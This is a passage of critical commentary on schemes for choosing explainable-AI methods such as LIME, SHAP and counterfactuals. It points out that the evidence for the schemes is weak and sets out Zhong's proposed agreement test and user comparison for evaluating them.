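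The evidence that schemes improve choices is weaker still. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* describes a bank where a loan officer, a rejected applicant and an executive each follow the scheme's questions to a suitable method. The example shows how the scheme is meant to work, but the users and their answers are invented. The scheme also puts LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals in the same category, local explanations based on features. The applicant would therefore still have to choose between a list of what counted against them and a change that would have reversed the decision.

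Zhong acknowledges that one person applied GFGE to three hand-picked methods, without measuring agreement or testing it with users. Zhong proposes a test in which researchers fix the rules in advance, choose unfamiliar methods by a stated procedure, and have at least two people classify them independently. The researchers would then report how often the people agreed and which steps they could not classify. The same test would suit any of the other schemes, including the five dimensions. To find out whether a scheme helps people choose better explanations, researchers would also need to give some people the scheme and others only a list of methods, then compare how well the chosen explanations worked.
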